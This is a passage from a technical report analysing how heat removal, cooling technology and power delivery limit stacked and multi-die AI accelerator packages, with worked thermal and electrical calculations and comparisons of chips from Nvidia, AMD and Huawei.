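*Beyond HBM-on-GPU* (Chen, Lofrano and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Belgian research institute imec, models a microbump layer 13 micrometres thick with a conductivity of 3.6 watts per metre per degree. That gives an R<sub>bond</sub> of 0.036, which adds about 3°C at 86 W/cm². The upper die's wiring, assumed to be 10 micrometres thick with a conductivity of 2 watts per metre per degree, adds another 4°C. The lower die then reaches about 133°C, compared with 83°C for a single die.

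The doubled heat flux accounts for 43°C of the extra 50°C, and burying the die accounts for only 7°C. Chen and colleagues found a similarly small effect of depth when they added a tier of memory-control circuits to a simulated stack, which raised the peak temperature by about 4°C.

An operator would need water at −10°C to bring the lower die back to 83°C with colder coolant alone. Otherwise the dies have to use less power. If the junction limit is 95°C and we ignore the small penalty for depth, the formula gives a limit of 110 W/cm² of footprint for the whole stack, however many dies share it. Two stacked dies could each use 55 W/cm², or 64 per cent of the H100's flux. Both could run at full power if they were side by side under a cooler of twice the area.

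Better bonding reduces the smaller part of the problem. Hybrid bonding, which needs no solder or filler, should conduct heat better than microbumps. But thermal resistance at the boundaries between materials matters more as the copper contacts shrink, according to *Thermal and Acoustic Measurements of Hybrid Bonding Stacks* (2026). Trapped voids can increase this resistance (*Thermal conductance across bonded SiOx-SiOx interfaces in hybrid bonding process*, 2026).

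Samsung has estimated how much hybrid bonding helps cool high-bandwidth memory in a package with two GPU dies and eight memory stacks. With liquid cooling, hybrid bonding cut the memory's internal thermal resistance by 12.9 per cent, according to *EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges, Microfluidic Cooling, Photonic Interconnects* (Ahmad, DC and colleagues, 2026). The memory's total thermal resistance fell by only 7.7 per cent, because heat still had to pass through the interface material and the cooler. Samsung estimates that the package could use about 4 per cent more power at the same temperature.

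### Hot spots

A processor doesn't produce heat evenly, so the flux in some areas can be much higher than the average of 86 W/cm². If a tenth of the die produces a third of the heat, the flux there is about 287 W/cm². Heat spreads sideways through the silicon, so the temperature doesn't rise in the same proportion, but the transistors there still reach their temperature limit first. The chip then has to slow down even though most of it is cool enough.

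Stacking makes hot spots worse because manufacturers thin the dies. A silicon layer conducts heat sideways in proportion to its thickness, so a 30-micrometre die spreads heat only 1/24 as well as a 720-micrometre one. *Opportunities and Challenges for 3D Systems and Their Design* (2025), which seems to be a repost of an older article, reports that peak temperature was about 50°C higher in thinned layers than in normal ones with the same power density at the hot spot. But it also cites studies that found the heat of a two-layer stack manageable.

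The position of the hot spots also matters. Memory usually runs cooler than a processor, but in a stack of logic dies, two hot blocks can sit one above the other. *A Review of Multiscale Thermal Modeling in Heterogeneous 3D ICs* (2026) cites early work on stacked processors in which this alignment raised the peak temperature. A designer can offset the blocks, though that may lengthen the wires that stacking is meant to shorten.

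Even the direction of the heat paths can matter. Chen and colleagues rotated the memory above a simulated GPU by 90 degrees while keeping the same power, capacity and bandwidth. More than half of the GPU's area became cooler, but the rotated layout was worse because the peak temperature rose from 118.7°C to 120.8°C. The share of the chip that cools is therefore not enough to choose between layouts.

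### Why memory sets a lower limit

The DRAM in an HBM stack stores each bit as charge in a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks away, so the memory has to refresh its contents regularly by reading and rewriting them. Heat makes the charge leak faster, and the extra refreshes take time that the processor could have used to read data. Logic circuits also leak more current and wear out faster when hot, but they don't need to be refreshed.

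Ray and colleagues assume that HBM doubles its refresh rate at 85°C and doubles it again at 95°C. Its bandwidth falls to 91 per cent of normal at the first step and 73 per cent at the second, while delays increase by 24 and 71 per cent. In their model, the memory starts losing bandwidth ten degrees before the GPU has to slow down. The actual temperatures depend on the manufacturer, and earlier studies place the steps between 75°C and 95°C. *A3D-MoE* (2025), a design for stacking memory on AI processors, uses 95°C as the maximum for DRAM, following the standards body JEDEC.

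In a side-by-side package, the memory has its own path to the cooler, but in a stack it has to tolerate a temperature at or near the processor's. Lofrano, Oprins and colleagues (2025), in *Thermal Impact of BSPDN for 3D Memory on Logic integrantion*, found that the stack is limited by the temperature of whichever component is on the bottom, memory or logic.

In Ray and colleagues' simulations, putting the GPU on top of the memory, next to the cooler, worked up to 3.7 per cent better than putting the memory on top, but it means the GPU's power has to come up through the memory. Heat slowed both stacked versions far more than the side-by-side one, yet both were still faster overall. Their speed advantage depends heavily on the assumption that stacking quadruples memory bandwidth.

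### Imec's simulation of memory on a GPU

Imec presented a simulation of memory stacked on a GPU at the International Electron Devices Meeting in December 2025. Silicon Semiconductor's *Imec mitigates thermal bottleneck in 3D HBM-on-GPU architectures* (2025) describes a model with four HBM stacks on top of one GPU, joined to it by microbumps. Each stack has twelve DRAM dies, and the cooler sits above the stacks. In the simulation, the GPU peaked at 141.7°C, compared with 69.1°C when the memory was beside it and the cooling was the same.

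With HBM stacked on a GPU, the main problem is that the GPU's heat has to pass through a dozen memory dies and the layers between them. HBM uses little power (Ray and colleagues assume 5 W per stack), so it barely increases the heat flux, unlike the second logic die in the earlier example.

Imec tried five changes:

- removing the base die from each HBM stack
- merging memory stacks into larger blocks
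- improving the layout of the "thermal silicon", blank pieces that conduct heat past the memory
- cooling the package from both sides
- halving the GPU's clock speed

Together, they brought the peak down to 70.8°C, about the same as the side-by-side version. Silicon Semiconductor gives a separate figure only for halving the clock frequency, which lowered the peak from 120°C to below 100°C, presumably after other changes had already lowered it by about 20°C. Halving the frequency also slowed training by 28 per cent.

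Halving a GPU's clock speed doubles the time taken by work that depends on the clock. If a training step took only 28 per cent longer at half speed, then such work filled only about 28 per cent of the original step. The rest of the step went to things that a slower clock doesn't affect, such as waiting for data. A workload with more arithmetic and less waiting would slow down more.

Imec's claim that the stacked package still outperforms the side-by-side one refers to performance per unit of package area. The stacked design takes up less room, so more GPUs fit in the same package. The comparison doesn't show that a single stacked GPU running at half its clock speed trains a model faster than a side-by-side one.

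In their follow-up study, Chen and colleagues started with an improved version of the stack and a realistic, uneven map of the GPU's power, which gave a peak temperature of 121.7°C. They then stood the memory dies on edge, like books on a shelf, and put slabs of heat-conducting material between them so that heat could travel straight up without crossing every die. With silicon slabs and the same memory capacity, the peak fell to 103.4°C.

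Better slabs allow more memory, but each increase in memory density offsets some of the cooling they provide. With copper slabs in a stack 5 mm high, the peak temperature rose from 100.2°C to 118.7°C as capacity doubled from 337 to 674 gigabytes. A 5 mm stack with diamond slabs reached 86.9°C, or 91.5°C if the manufacturer used smaller memory dies with moulding compound between them. All of these stacks would need further cooling or a slower clock before the memory could run at its normal refresh rate throughout. These results come from simulations, and diamond slabs of this size would be unusual in a mass-produced package.

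### Huawei's stacked phone chip

Measurements of stacked logic in a commercial chip come from Huawei. Tingbo He (2026), in *Huawei's τ Chip Was Supposed to Melt?*, describes the Kirin 2026, a phone processor in which Huawei split circuits across two bonded tiers. A signal that used to cross a long horizontal wire can now take a short vertical one. The power that switching circuits use is

$$P = \alpha C V^2 f$$

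where α is the share of circuits that switch in each cycle, C is the capacitance of the wires and transistors, V is the voltage and f is the clock speed. Shorter wires reduce C. Because the voltage counts twice, lowering it saves even more.

The table compares two parts of the chip with the same parts of its single-layer predecessor, doing the same work. It also makes the same comparison for next year's version of one of those parts. Power density is power divided by footprint.

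| Part | Change in power | Change in power density |
|---|---|---|
| AI processor | −66% | −73% |
| Signal processor, first version | −25% | +24% |
| Signal processor, next year's version | −47% | Lower |

The AI processor's footprint apparently grew by about a quarter, since its power density fell by more than its power did. If the processor fills both tiers, it has around two and a half times as much silicon as before. Huawei spread the work across the extra circuits, which let it cut the clock speed by 63 per cent and the voltage from 0.85 to 0.55 volts. Most of the power saving therefore seems to come from running more silicon at a lower speed and voltage. Stacking made room for that silicon in a phone, but a larger flat die could have given much of the same benefit.

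The signal processor is closer to the case that worries engineers, because its footprint shrank by 40 per cent but its power fell by only 25 per cent, so more heat had to be removed from each square millimetre.

At full speed, the AI processor performs 141 per cent more operations per second than its predecessor, and its power density is higher. A data-centre operator would usually want to run at full speed, because an idle or slowed accelerator earns less. The figures come from the chip's maker and describe a phone processor, which uses a few watts, while an AI accelerator uses hundreds. They are good evidence that stacking doesn't always raise power density, but a designer couldn't use them to work out how to cool two H100s in one footprint.

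### Cooling from the outside

Air is the simplest coolant but the least effective. If the coolant warms by 10°C, removing 700 W takes about 3,500 litres of air a minute but only about 1 litre of water. Even so, Nvidia's DGX H100 server cools eight 700 W processors with fans and large heat sinks, in rooms at up to 30°C, so air can remove an average of 86 W/cm² in a mass-produced product. The fans use a lot of electricity, however, and Semiconductor Engineering's *Novel Assembly Approaches For 3D Device Stacks* reports that pumps for liquid cooling use far less.

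A cold plate is a metal block with liquid flowing through it, pressed against the package. Nvidia's racks of 72 B200s use them. TSMC tested how much heat they can remove from a mock-up with heaters in place of processors, using water at 40°C. Ahmad and colleagues report that a cold plate removed 1.9 to 2.3 kW from a lidded package at 1 to 2 litres a minute. Taking the lid off, which leaves the heat fewer layers to cross, raised this to between 2.5 and 3.0 kW. Above 4 litres a minute, increasing the flow made no difference with or without the lid, because the interface material had become the limit on heat removal.

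The heaters covered about 1,400 mm², roughly half of an interposer 3.3 times the reticle limit, so the lidless result is about 180 to 210 W/cm². Two H100 dies in one footprint would produce 172 W/cm², just below that range, so a lidless cold plate might be able to cool them. But TSMC didn't stack the heated dies, and hot spots and the extra few degrees in a buried die could easily eliminate the margin.

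Two-phase cooling removes heat by letting the liquid coolant boil. Boiling off a gram of water absorbs about 54 times as much heat as warming it by 10°C, and the liquid stays near its boiling point throughout. Water at normal pressure boils at 100°C, which is too hot for DRAM, so a package containing memory would need water at lower pressure or a different fluid. Designers also have to prevent dryout, in which vapour covers part of the surface and the temperature there rises quickly.

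Double-sided cooling removes heat from both the top and the underside of a stack. In the worked example, two dies with a cooler each would return to about 83°C, since neither would have to pass its heat through the other. A third die between them would have no side free for a cooler. The package's power and data connections are also on its underside, so a cooler there has to share the space. Imec included double-sided cooling in its simulations.

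### Cooling inside the silicon

A designer can remove several of these layers by running the coolant through the chip itself. David Tuckerman and Fabian Pease of Stanford University demonstrated this in 1981, in *High-Performance Heat Sinking for VLSI*. They etched narrow channels into the back of a piece of silicon of about 1 cm² and pumped water through them. The silicon shed 790 W/cm² while running 71°C hotter than the incoming water. That is an R of 0.09, less than a fifth of the value assumed for the H100 above. They used an evenly heated test piece, though, and a larger chip needs longer channels or more of them.

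Microsoft announced tests of etched channels in September 2025. Microsoft's *Microfluidic cooling* (2025) claims up to three times the performance of a cold plate and a 65 per cent smaller maximum temperature rise inside a GPU. The two figures are consistent, since a third of the thermal resistance would give about a third of the temperature rise. heise online's *Liquid cooling for CPUs* notes that Microsoft gave only relative improvements, so nobody outside the company could work out the heat flux.

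Microsoft followed this in 2026 with results from a working Nvidia GH200, which combines a GPU with a general-purpose processor. At 1 litre a minute, the resistance between the GPU's transistors and the incoming coolant was 51 to 60 per cent lower than with conventional cooling, according to Ahmad and colleagues. The HBM, which still had a cold plate, improved by only 27 to 37 per cent. In the worked example, the GPU's reduction in R would bring the buried die from 133°C to about 82 to 90°C, roughly what a single die reaches under an ordinary cold plate. The GH200's GPU isn't stacked, however, so Microsoft has yet to show this reduction in a stack.

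Narrow channels can clog or erode. Microsoft recorded nine possible clogs, most of them early on, in about 4,370 observations over six months, and found no measurable erosion. One machine completed three weeks of repeated benchmarks and another week of continuous operation. An operator with tens of thousands of chips would want a much longer record. Microsoft is still testing how often whole clusters fail.

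TSMC tested tiny silicon pillars instead of channels, on the same mock-up it used in its cold-plate tests. At 2 litres a minute, the pillars did no better than the lidless cold plate. But because there was no interface material, cooling kept improving as the flow increased, and the package dissipated 4 kW at 4 litres a minute and 5.3 kW at 8. TSMC had to form the pillars after attaching the dies to the interposer, and to develop a sealant that holds when the package warps.

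Cooling channels on the back of the top die don't reach the dies below it. In *Two-phase Liquid Cooling of Vertically Stacked High-Power Chips*, Feng, Tang and colleagues sent water through both chips in a stack of two test chips, each 1 cm² in area. The lower chip produced up to 126 W and the upper one up to 140 W, for a total of 266 W per cm² of footprint. The upper chip stayed cooler because it had water on both sides. The lower chip passed 100°C, and the water in it began to boil.

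The pumping power works out at only about 0.7 W at the highest flow, 685 millilitres a minute, where the pressure drop was 62.7 kilopascals. But the channels take up room that a stack needs for wiring. Vertical connections have to run through the pins, which are 150 micrometres apart. One connection per pin gives about 4,400 per square centimetre, compared with a million for hybrid bonding at a spacing of 10 micrometres. A designer who cools every tier this way therefore loses much of the bandwidth that makes stacking attractive.

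### Laboratory results and volume products

The fluxes below are averages over the heated footprint. The tests used different temperature limits, so they give only a rough ranking.

| Method | Flux (W/cm²) | Conditions | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air | 86 | H100 server, room air | Volume product |
| Cold plate with lid | about 130–160 | Heaters, 40°C water | Cold plates in volume, flux from a laboratory |
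| Cold plate without lid | about 180–210 | Heaters, 40°C water | Laboratory |
| Silicon pillars | about 370 | Heaters, 40°C water at 8 litres a minute | Laboratory |
| Etched channels | 790 | 1 cm² of silicon, 71°C rise | Laboratory |
| Channels in both tiers | 266 | Two 1 cm² chips, one above 100°C | Laboratory |

Etched channels have worked in the laboratory for 45 years, but manufacturers had little reason to adopt them while cheaper methods were good enough. Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s In-Chip Microfluidics Technology Resets the Limits of AI Cooling* lists the remaining obstacles as manufacturing at scale, common standards and reliability.

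The US defence research agency DARPA is funding work on taller stacks. In the first phase of its programme, two companies cooled three tiers that shared 4 kW equally, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Teledyne, HRL move forward on scalable thermal management*. The next target is five tiers and 6.8 kW. DARPA's *Minitherms3D* says heat is one reason current stacking is limited to low-power logic tiers.

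AMD's MI325X fits that description, since its base dies do no AI arithmetic and its computing dies sit on top, next to the cooler. AMD rates the package at 1,000 W, or about 68 W/cm² over the roughly 1,480 mm² of the base dies, which is less than the H100's figure calculated the same way. AMD sells this stacked processor in volume by keeping most of the heat in one tier and giving that tier a large footprint, so the product doesn't show whether two full-power computing tiers can share a footprint.

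## How much power can be delivered into a package?

A package receives electrical power at a very low voltage and turns all of it into heat. In *Toward Multi-kW Power Delivery Methodologies for Advanced 3D Heterogeneous Integration*, Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the supply voltage of today's chiplets as 0.6 to 0.8 V and think it could fall to 0.5 V. Designers prefer low voltages because a circuit's power use rises with the square of the voltage. But current is power divided by voltage, so a package that uses 1,000 W at 0.8 V needs 1,250 A.

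Some of that power turns into heat before it reaches a transistor. If the path has a resistance R, the loss is

$$P_{\text{loss}} = I^2 R = \left(\frac{P}{V}\right)^2 R$$

A 1,000 W package at 0.8 V draws 1,250 A and loses 31 W if that current passes through a resistance of 20 millionths of an ohm (20 µΩ). A 2,000 W package at the same voltage and resistance draws 2,500 A and loses 125 W, so doubling the power quadruples the loss. Lowering the voltage at a fixed power also increases the loss. At 0.6 V, the 1,000 W package would draw 1,667 A and lose 56 W.

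### What the leading packages draw

AMD's MI325X uses up to 1,000 W and its successor, the MI355X, up to 1,400 W, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD's Instinct MI355X accelerator will reportedly consume 1,400 watts*. Nvidia's B200 uses 1,000 W, or up to 1,200 W in some systems, according to specifications compiled by Andy Sun. The highest figure is 2,300 W for Nvidia's Rubin GPU, up from an earlier 1,800 W, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct*. This is a press report, not an Nvidia specification.

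The table shows the current each package would need if all its power arrived at 0.8 V, and the power that would be lost in the same 20 µΩ of resistance.

| Package | Power (W) | Current at 0.8 V (A) | Loss through 20 µΩ (W) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 700 | 875 | 15 |
| AMD MI325X | 1,000 | 1,250 | 31 |
| Nvidia B200, highest setting | 1,200 | 1,500 | 45 |
| AMD MI355X | 1,400 | 1,750 | 61 |
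| Nvidia Rubin (reported) | 2,300 | 2,875 | 165 |

The real currents are somewhat lower because the memory and some other circuits run at higher voltages. If three quarters of Rubin's power goes to logic at 0.8 V, the logic draws about 2,160 A. *Emerging Vertical Power Delivery in AI Data Centers* (Zahner, Habibi and Ferdowsi, 2026) cites projections that processors would reach 2,000 A by 2028, so Rubin would reach that level about two years early.

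AMD launched the MI455X in July 2026. ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive* describes higher power as the trade-off for its extra performance.

### When the load changes quickly

Resistance also lowers the supply voltage. At 1,250 A, 20 µΩ causes a drop of 25 mV, or about 3 per cent of 0.8 V. According to Yue and colleagues, designers usually allow 10 per cent for all supply noise, of which only 2 to 3 per cent is for steady current. Designers keep most of the rest for sudden changes in current.

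A GPU going from idle to full load can increase its current by 2,000 A per microsecond or more, according to Zahner and colleagues. Any loop of wire has some inductance, L, which opposes a change in current and causes a temporary voltage drop, or droop:

$$\Delta V = L\,\frac{dI}{dt}$$

At that rate, 20 picohenries lowers the voltage by 40 mV, which is 5 per cent of the chip's 0.8 V supply. Zahner and colleagues simulated a circuit board with a single voltage regulator, the device that converts the board's supply to the low voltage the chip needs. The loop had an inductance of 3.36 nanohenries with the regulator 50 mm to the side of the chip and 1.77 nanohenries with the regulator directly underneath. Changing the current that fast through even the shorter loop would take 3.5 V, more than four times the chip's supply voltage. A real board has many regulators in parallel, which divides the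 inductance, but reaching 20 picohenries would take almost 90 of them under the chip.

Regulators are also too slow to follow the chip's fastest changes in current. They typically respond to changes up to about 1 MHz, or roughly one per microsecond. Until they respond, the chip draws on capacitors, which store charge nearby. Large capacitors on the board supply the most charge but respond slowly, while small ones on the package and the die respond faster but run out sooner.

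Engineers express the requirement as a maximum impedance, the allowed droop divided by the largest step in current. For a droop of 40 mV and a step of 1,000 A, the limit is 40 µΩ. The supply network's impedance should stay below that limit from steady current up to several hundred megahertz. The network's inductances and capacitances resonate at certain frequencies, and droops from different stages can add up, depending on when the load changes.

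Guarding against droop takes extra power even when no droop occurs. To make sure a chip's voltage never falls below 0.8 V, its designer might set the supply 5 per cent higher. Switching power then rises by about 10 per cent, or 100 W in a package that would otherwise use 1,000 W.

A silicon interposer can hold fast capacitors close to the dies. Manufacturers etch deep trenches into the silicon and line them with layers that store charge. TSMC already offers these capacitors in its interposers. Zahner and colleagues report a manufactured version with 340 nanofarads per mm², so 858 mm² of it, the area of one reticle, would provide about 290 microfarads. If the dies suddenly needed 1,000 A more than the regulators were supplying, these capacitors would keep the droop under 40 mV for about 12 nanoseconds. At 1,500 nanofarads per mm², the top of the range Zahner and colleagues list, they would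 do so for about 50 nanoseconds. Larger capacitors on the package and board still have to cover most of the microsecond before the regulators respond.

### How much current the contacts can carry

High currents also wear out the metal. Moving electrons gradually push metal atoms along with them, which opens gaps in some places and builds up metal in others. This process, called electromigration, is worst in power wiring because the current flows in the same direction for years. Engineers usually estimate a conductor's lifetime with Black's equation:

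$$t = A\,j^{-n}\,e^{E_a/kT}$$

Here j is the current density (current per unit of cross-sectional area), T is the absolute temperature, k is Boltzmann's constant, and A, n and E<sub>a</sub> depend on the metal and its surroundings. If n is 2, doubling the current density cuts the lifetime to a quarter. If E<sub>a</sub> is 0.9 electronvolts, a conductor at 105°C lasts about half as long as one at 95°C.

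Designers therefore limit the current in each solder bump that connects a die to the package. If the limit is 0.1 A, a 1,250 A supply needs 12,500 bumps to bring the current in and another 12,500 to carry it back out. At a spacing of 130 micrometres, about 48,000 bumps fit under a die the size of an H100's, so the power supply would use just over half of them. Smaller bumps fit more densely, but each carries less current, so the total current they can carry hardly changes.

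If half of the bumps carry data, the rest can supply about 118 W per cm² of die at 0.8 V. That is close to the 110 W/cm² that the cooler in the earlier H100 example could remove. The two figures depend on different assumptions, so the match is partly coincidence, but it suggests that better cooling alone might not let a designer put much more power into the same footprint.

Silicon bridges also make it harder to deliver power. According to Zahner and colleagues, the part of a die over a bridge can't draw power from directly below, so current has to reach it sideways.

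### Power for the upper dies in a stack

If the cooler sits on top of a stack and the board is underneath, the current for the upper dies has to pass through the lower ones. It travels through through-silicon vias (TSVs), vertical copper connections that run through a die. Suppose N identical dies each draw a current I, and each level of connections has a resistance r. The lowest level carries the current for all N dies and the highest level carries it for only one, so the total loss is

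$$P_{\text{loss}} = I^2 r\,(1^2 + 2^2 + \dots + N^2)$$

If each die in a stack draws current I through the layers below it, and each layer's supply path has resistance r, the resistive loss is 5I²r for two dies, compared with 2I²r for the same dies side by side. For four dies it is 30I²r, compared with 4I²r.

The lowest die also loses some area to the TSVs that carry power to the dies above. If each TSV carries 0.1 A and occupies a 20-micrometre square, including clearance, supplying a 1,000 W die above would take 25,000 TSVs, counting the return path. They would cover 10 mm², or a little over 1 per cent of an H100-sized die.

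The disruption to the wiring is a bigger problem. *Opportunities and Challenges for 3D Systems and Their Design* explains that a power TSV has to continue through all the wiring layers above the transistors because thin signal wires can't carry large currents vertically. The article recommends placing power TSVs on a regular grid and fitting groups of signal connections into the gaps. Designers of the lower die then have to arrange its circuits around a grid that powers the die above.

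Stacked memory is an easier case because it uses less power. *Characterization and Mitigation of Electromigration Effects in TSV-Based Power Delivery Network* (2021) describes a memory stack in which each bank of DRAM has clusters of 32 power and 32 ground TSVs along its top and bottom edges. Clustering is the more common arrangement, but it limits how much current the stack can carry before the voltage drops too far.

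The bumps under the lowest die are the tightest limit in this example. Two 1,000 W dies need 2,500 A. At 0.1 A per bump, that takes 25,000 bumps to supply the current and another 25,000 to return it. Only 48,000 fit, which is too few for power even if none are used for data.

AMD avoids part of this problem by putting little computing in its base dies, but almost all the power for the computing dies still passes through the base dies. In the MI455X, eight computing dies share two dies for cache and connections, according to Jon Peddie Research's *AMD Instinct 455X targets Nvidia's Rubin directly*.

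### Moving the voltage regulator

Most AI systems have their regulators beside the package, so current crosses several centimetres of board to reach the chip. Vertical power delivery puts the regulators on the back of the board, directly below the processor. Zahner and colleagues report that this can cut the resistance of the path by a factor of up to 19 and bring it down to 5 to 7 µΩ. At 1,250 A, a path with that resistance loses 8 to 11 W. If the factor of 19 applies to the same design, the path from regulators beside the package would have lost about 150 to 210 W. The 5 to 7 µΩ figure comes from a 2020 white paper by Vicor, which sells power modules for vertical power delivery.

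The regulators cause most of the remaining loss. One vertical design in Zahner and colleagues' survey converts 48 V to 1 V at up to 1,500 A. Its efficiency peaks at 92.7 per cent but falls to 85.7 per cent at full load, where it wastes about 250 W.

In vertical power delivery, the voltage regulators also have to fit under the package. At 0.287 A per mm², that 1,500 A design covers about 5,200 mm², or about six times the area of the largest standard die. Researchers have proposed a target of 1 A per mm² in a module less than 5 mm high, and none of the 22 designs in the survey meets it. The densest reaches 0.71 A per mm² but is 8.4 mm high. Companies sell vertical modules, including one rated at 1,000 A, but the usual method is still to place the regulators beside the package.

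A designer can also put the last stage of conversion inside the package, so that power enters at a higher voltage and needs less current. At 1.8 V, for example, 1,000 W takes 556 A, and the loss through 20 µΩ falls from 31 W to 6 W. The bigger benefit is that fewer bumps are needed for power. If the internal regulators are 90 per cent efficient, the two-die stack would need about 24,700 power and ground bumps instead of 50,000, which would free about half of them for data.

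Ordinary processors have had built-in voltage regulators for more than a decade. Those in Intel's fourth-generation Core chips convert 1.8 V to about 1 V. Regulators now have to handle far more current in the same space. Zahner and colleagues describe an experimental 16-nanometre regulator that delivers 7 A from about 1.23 mm² of silicon, with a peak efficiency of 90.6 per cent. Supplying 1,250 A would take about 180 of these, with a total area of about 220 mm².

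The heat from this conversion also stays in the package. Yue and colleagues set a goal of 90 per cent efficiency from the board's supply to the chip. If the first stage, outside the package, is 98 per cent efficient, the rest of the path must be 91.8 per cent efficient. For a 2,000 W load, the rest of the path would still lose about 180 W, much of it next to the chips that are hardest to cool.

Moving a regulator the last few millimetres towards the chip has a smaller effect on the steady voltage drop. *Design Space Exploration of Power Delivery For Advanced Packaging Technologies* (2020) compared several regulator positions. A chip stacked directly on its regulator had 24 per cent less voltage drop than a chip with four regulators beside it in the package, and 15.9 per cent less than one with regulators on the package's underside.

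Stacked dies could also be powered in series. If a designer connects two equal dies across 1.6 V instead of supplying each with 0.8 V, the same current flows through both, which halves the number of power connections. But the two dies have to draw the same current at every moment, or a regulator has to make up the difference, and AI processors swing between nearly idle and full load. Yue and colleagues describe the method as not yet mainstream.

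### Power wiring on the back of the die

Inside a conventional die, power reaches the transistors through the same layers of wiring that carry signals. The wires get narrower towards the transistors, so their resistance rises. Back-side power delivery moves the power wires to the other side of the silicon, which leaves the front free for signals. The layers on the back are wider and thicker (*Design Space Exploration of Backside Clock Meshes for 2 nm GAAFET BSPDN*, 2026), which lowers the resistance inside the die but not in the board or the bumps.

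Intel calls its version PowerVia, and reported in 2023 that a test chip using it had over 30 per cent less voltage droop and ran 6 per cent faster. Intel now uses PowerVia in its 18A manufacturing process. TSMC plans to start mass production of its version, in its A16 process, in the last quarter of 2026. Digital Citizen's *TSMC's A16 node brings backside power to its Angstrom era chips* expects products in 2027 or 2028. None of the accelerators in the table above uses back-side power.

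Wccftech's *TSMC A16 Node Promises Speed Boost, Power Cut Over 2nm* reports gains for A16 of up to 10 per cent in performance and 20 per cent in power efficiency. TSMC changed the transistors as well as the power wiring, so these figures don't show how much the wiring contributes.

Like thinning the dies in a stack, back-side wiring can make hot spots worse, because the manufacturer has to grind away nearly all the silicon under the transistors to reach them from behind. *Thermal Implications of Non-Uniform Power* (Chen, Di Todaro and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding that hot spots in an unstacked server processor can be up to 14°C hotter with back-side power than with front-side power.

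They then simulated a server processor with cache memory stacked on top of its computing die. In the front-side version, the transistors had 5 micrometres of silicon beneath them, with a thermal conductivity of 135 watts per metre per degree. In the back-side version, a layer of power wiring with a conductivity of 71 replaced this silicon. But the back-side design removed a layer of wiring between the two dies, so heat could travel upwards more easily.

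In the simulation, the back-side version had the lower peak temperature when power was spread evenly over each core, but the higher one with a detailed power map from a real program, because the heat came from small areas and couldn't spread out. Concentrating the same total power into fewer spots widened the gap. The simulation assumed air cooling, so the size of the effect could differ under a cold plate. Still, an early design study that assumes even heating could favour the wrong version.

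### Higher voltages in the rack

The same arithmetic gives the current needed by a whole rack of servers. A rack of 72 B200s uses about 120 kW, which takes 2,500 A at the usual 48 V. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shows off Rubin Ultra with 600,000-Watt Kyber racks and infrastructure* describes racks of up to 600 kW that Nvidia plans to ship in the second half of 2027. Zahner and colleagues say Nvidia is targeting more than 1 MW per rack. At 48 V, 1 MW would take almost 21,000 A.

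In 2025, Nvidia introduced a design that distributes power at 800 V. At that voltage, a 1 MW rack needs 1,250 A, the same current as a 1,000 W package at 0.8 V. With the same copper, the resistive loss is about 280 times lower than at 48 V. In practice, an operator would install thinner cables and accept a smaller reduction in loss. Nvidia claims that the design uses up to 45 per cent less copper and, by removing some conversion stages, can raise overall efficiency by up to 5 per cent.

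Zahner and colleagues still treat 800 V as an architecture for the next generation of data centres. The higher voltage also doesn't reduce the current entering the package, because the regulators have to convert the supply to less than 1 V.

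## Does better packaging raise the practical compute ceiling?

Better packaging raises the amount of computing power a company can put in one package. Nvidia's Rubin, on sale since 2026, has 28 times the TPP of the A100 from 2020, partly because it joins two large dies where the A100 had one. But a company that puts two dies in each package and makes half as many packages ends up with the same total computing power.

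The package's compute ceiling therefore matters less to anyone building a large cluster than two other ceilings. Heat and energy use determine how much computing fits in a given footprint, and the supply of wafers and electricity determines how much a company or country can have in total.

### Where the growth since 2020 came from

The table uses ratings for dense matrices. Several recent chips get their highest TPP from 4-, 6- or 8-bit numbers, so the table lists 16-bit TPP separately. A dash means no reliable public figure exists.

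| Package | Logic area (mm²) | TPP | TPP at 16 bits | TPP per mm² | Power (W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 826 | 4,992 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 |
| Nvidia H100 | 814 | 15,824 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 700 |
| Nvidia B200 | about 1,700 | 36,000 | 36,000 | 21 | 1,000–1,200 |
| Nvidia B300 | about 1,700 | 54,000 | 36,000 | 31 | 1,100 |
| Nvidia Rubin | about 1,700 | 140,000 | 64,000 | 82 | 2,300 (reported) |
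| AMD MI325X | about 2,400 | 20,912 | 20,912 | 8.7 | 1,000 |
| AMD MI355X | – | 60,400 | 40,300 | – | 1,400 |
| AMD MI455X | – | 161,000 | 80,000 | – | 1,700 to over 2,000 (estimates) |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 1,330 | 12,500 | 12,500 | 9.4 | – |
| Huawei Atlas 350 | about 800 | 6,240 | – | 7.8 | 600 |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 46,225 | about 250,000 | about 250,000 | 5.4 | 23,000 (whole system) |

Nvidia describes Rubin as two reticle-limited computing dies in one package but gives no area, so the table assumes 858 mm² for each computing die in Rubin, the B200 and the B300. The chip count in Nvidia's specifications implies that Rubin has two more dies. If those have non-planar transistors, Rubin's performance density under the US rules is below 82. The table's wattage for Rubin comes from an unofficial source cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance*. The article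 also projects about 1,700 W for AMD's MI455X, but ServeTheHome thinks that chip uses more than 2,000 W.

The MI355X shows how much the number format can affect a chip's TPP. AMD rates it at about 10,070 trillion operations per second for both 4-bit and 6-bit numbers. The 6-bit rate gives a TPP of 60,400, which is 50% higher than the chip's TPP at 16 bits.

From the A100 to Rubin, TPP grew 28-fold. The area of computing silicon grew 2.1 times, and 16-bit performance per mm² grew 6.2 times. The remaining factor of 2.2 came from faster processing of low-precision numbers. Nearly all the increase in area came between the H100 and the B200, when Nvidia went from one die to two. Rubin has about the same area of computing silicon as the B200 but 3.9 times the TPP.

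AMD publishes transistor counts for its two latest packages, but not die areas. Wccftech's *AMD Instinct MI350 GPU* describes eight 3-nanometre computing dies on 6-nanometre base dies, with 185 billion transistors in all. The MI455X also has eight computing dies, now made on a 2-nanometre process, and 320 billion transistors, according to AMD. It doubles the MI350's 16-bit speed with 73 per cent more transistors, so each transistor does only about 16 per cent more 16-bit arithmetic.

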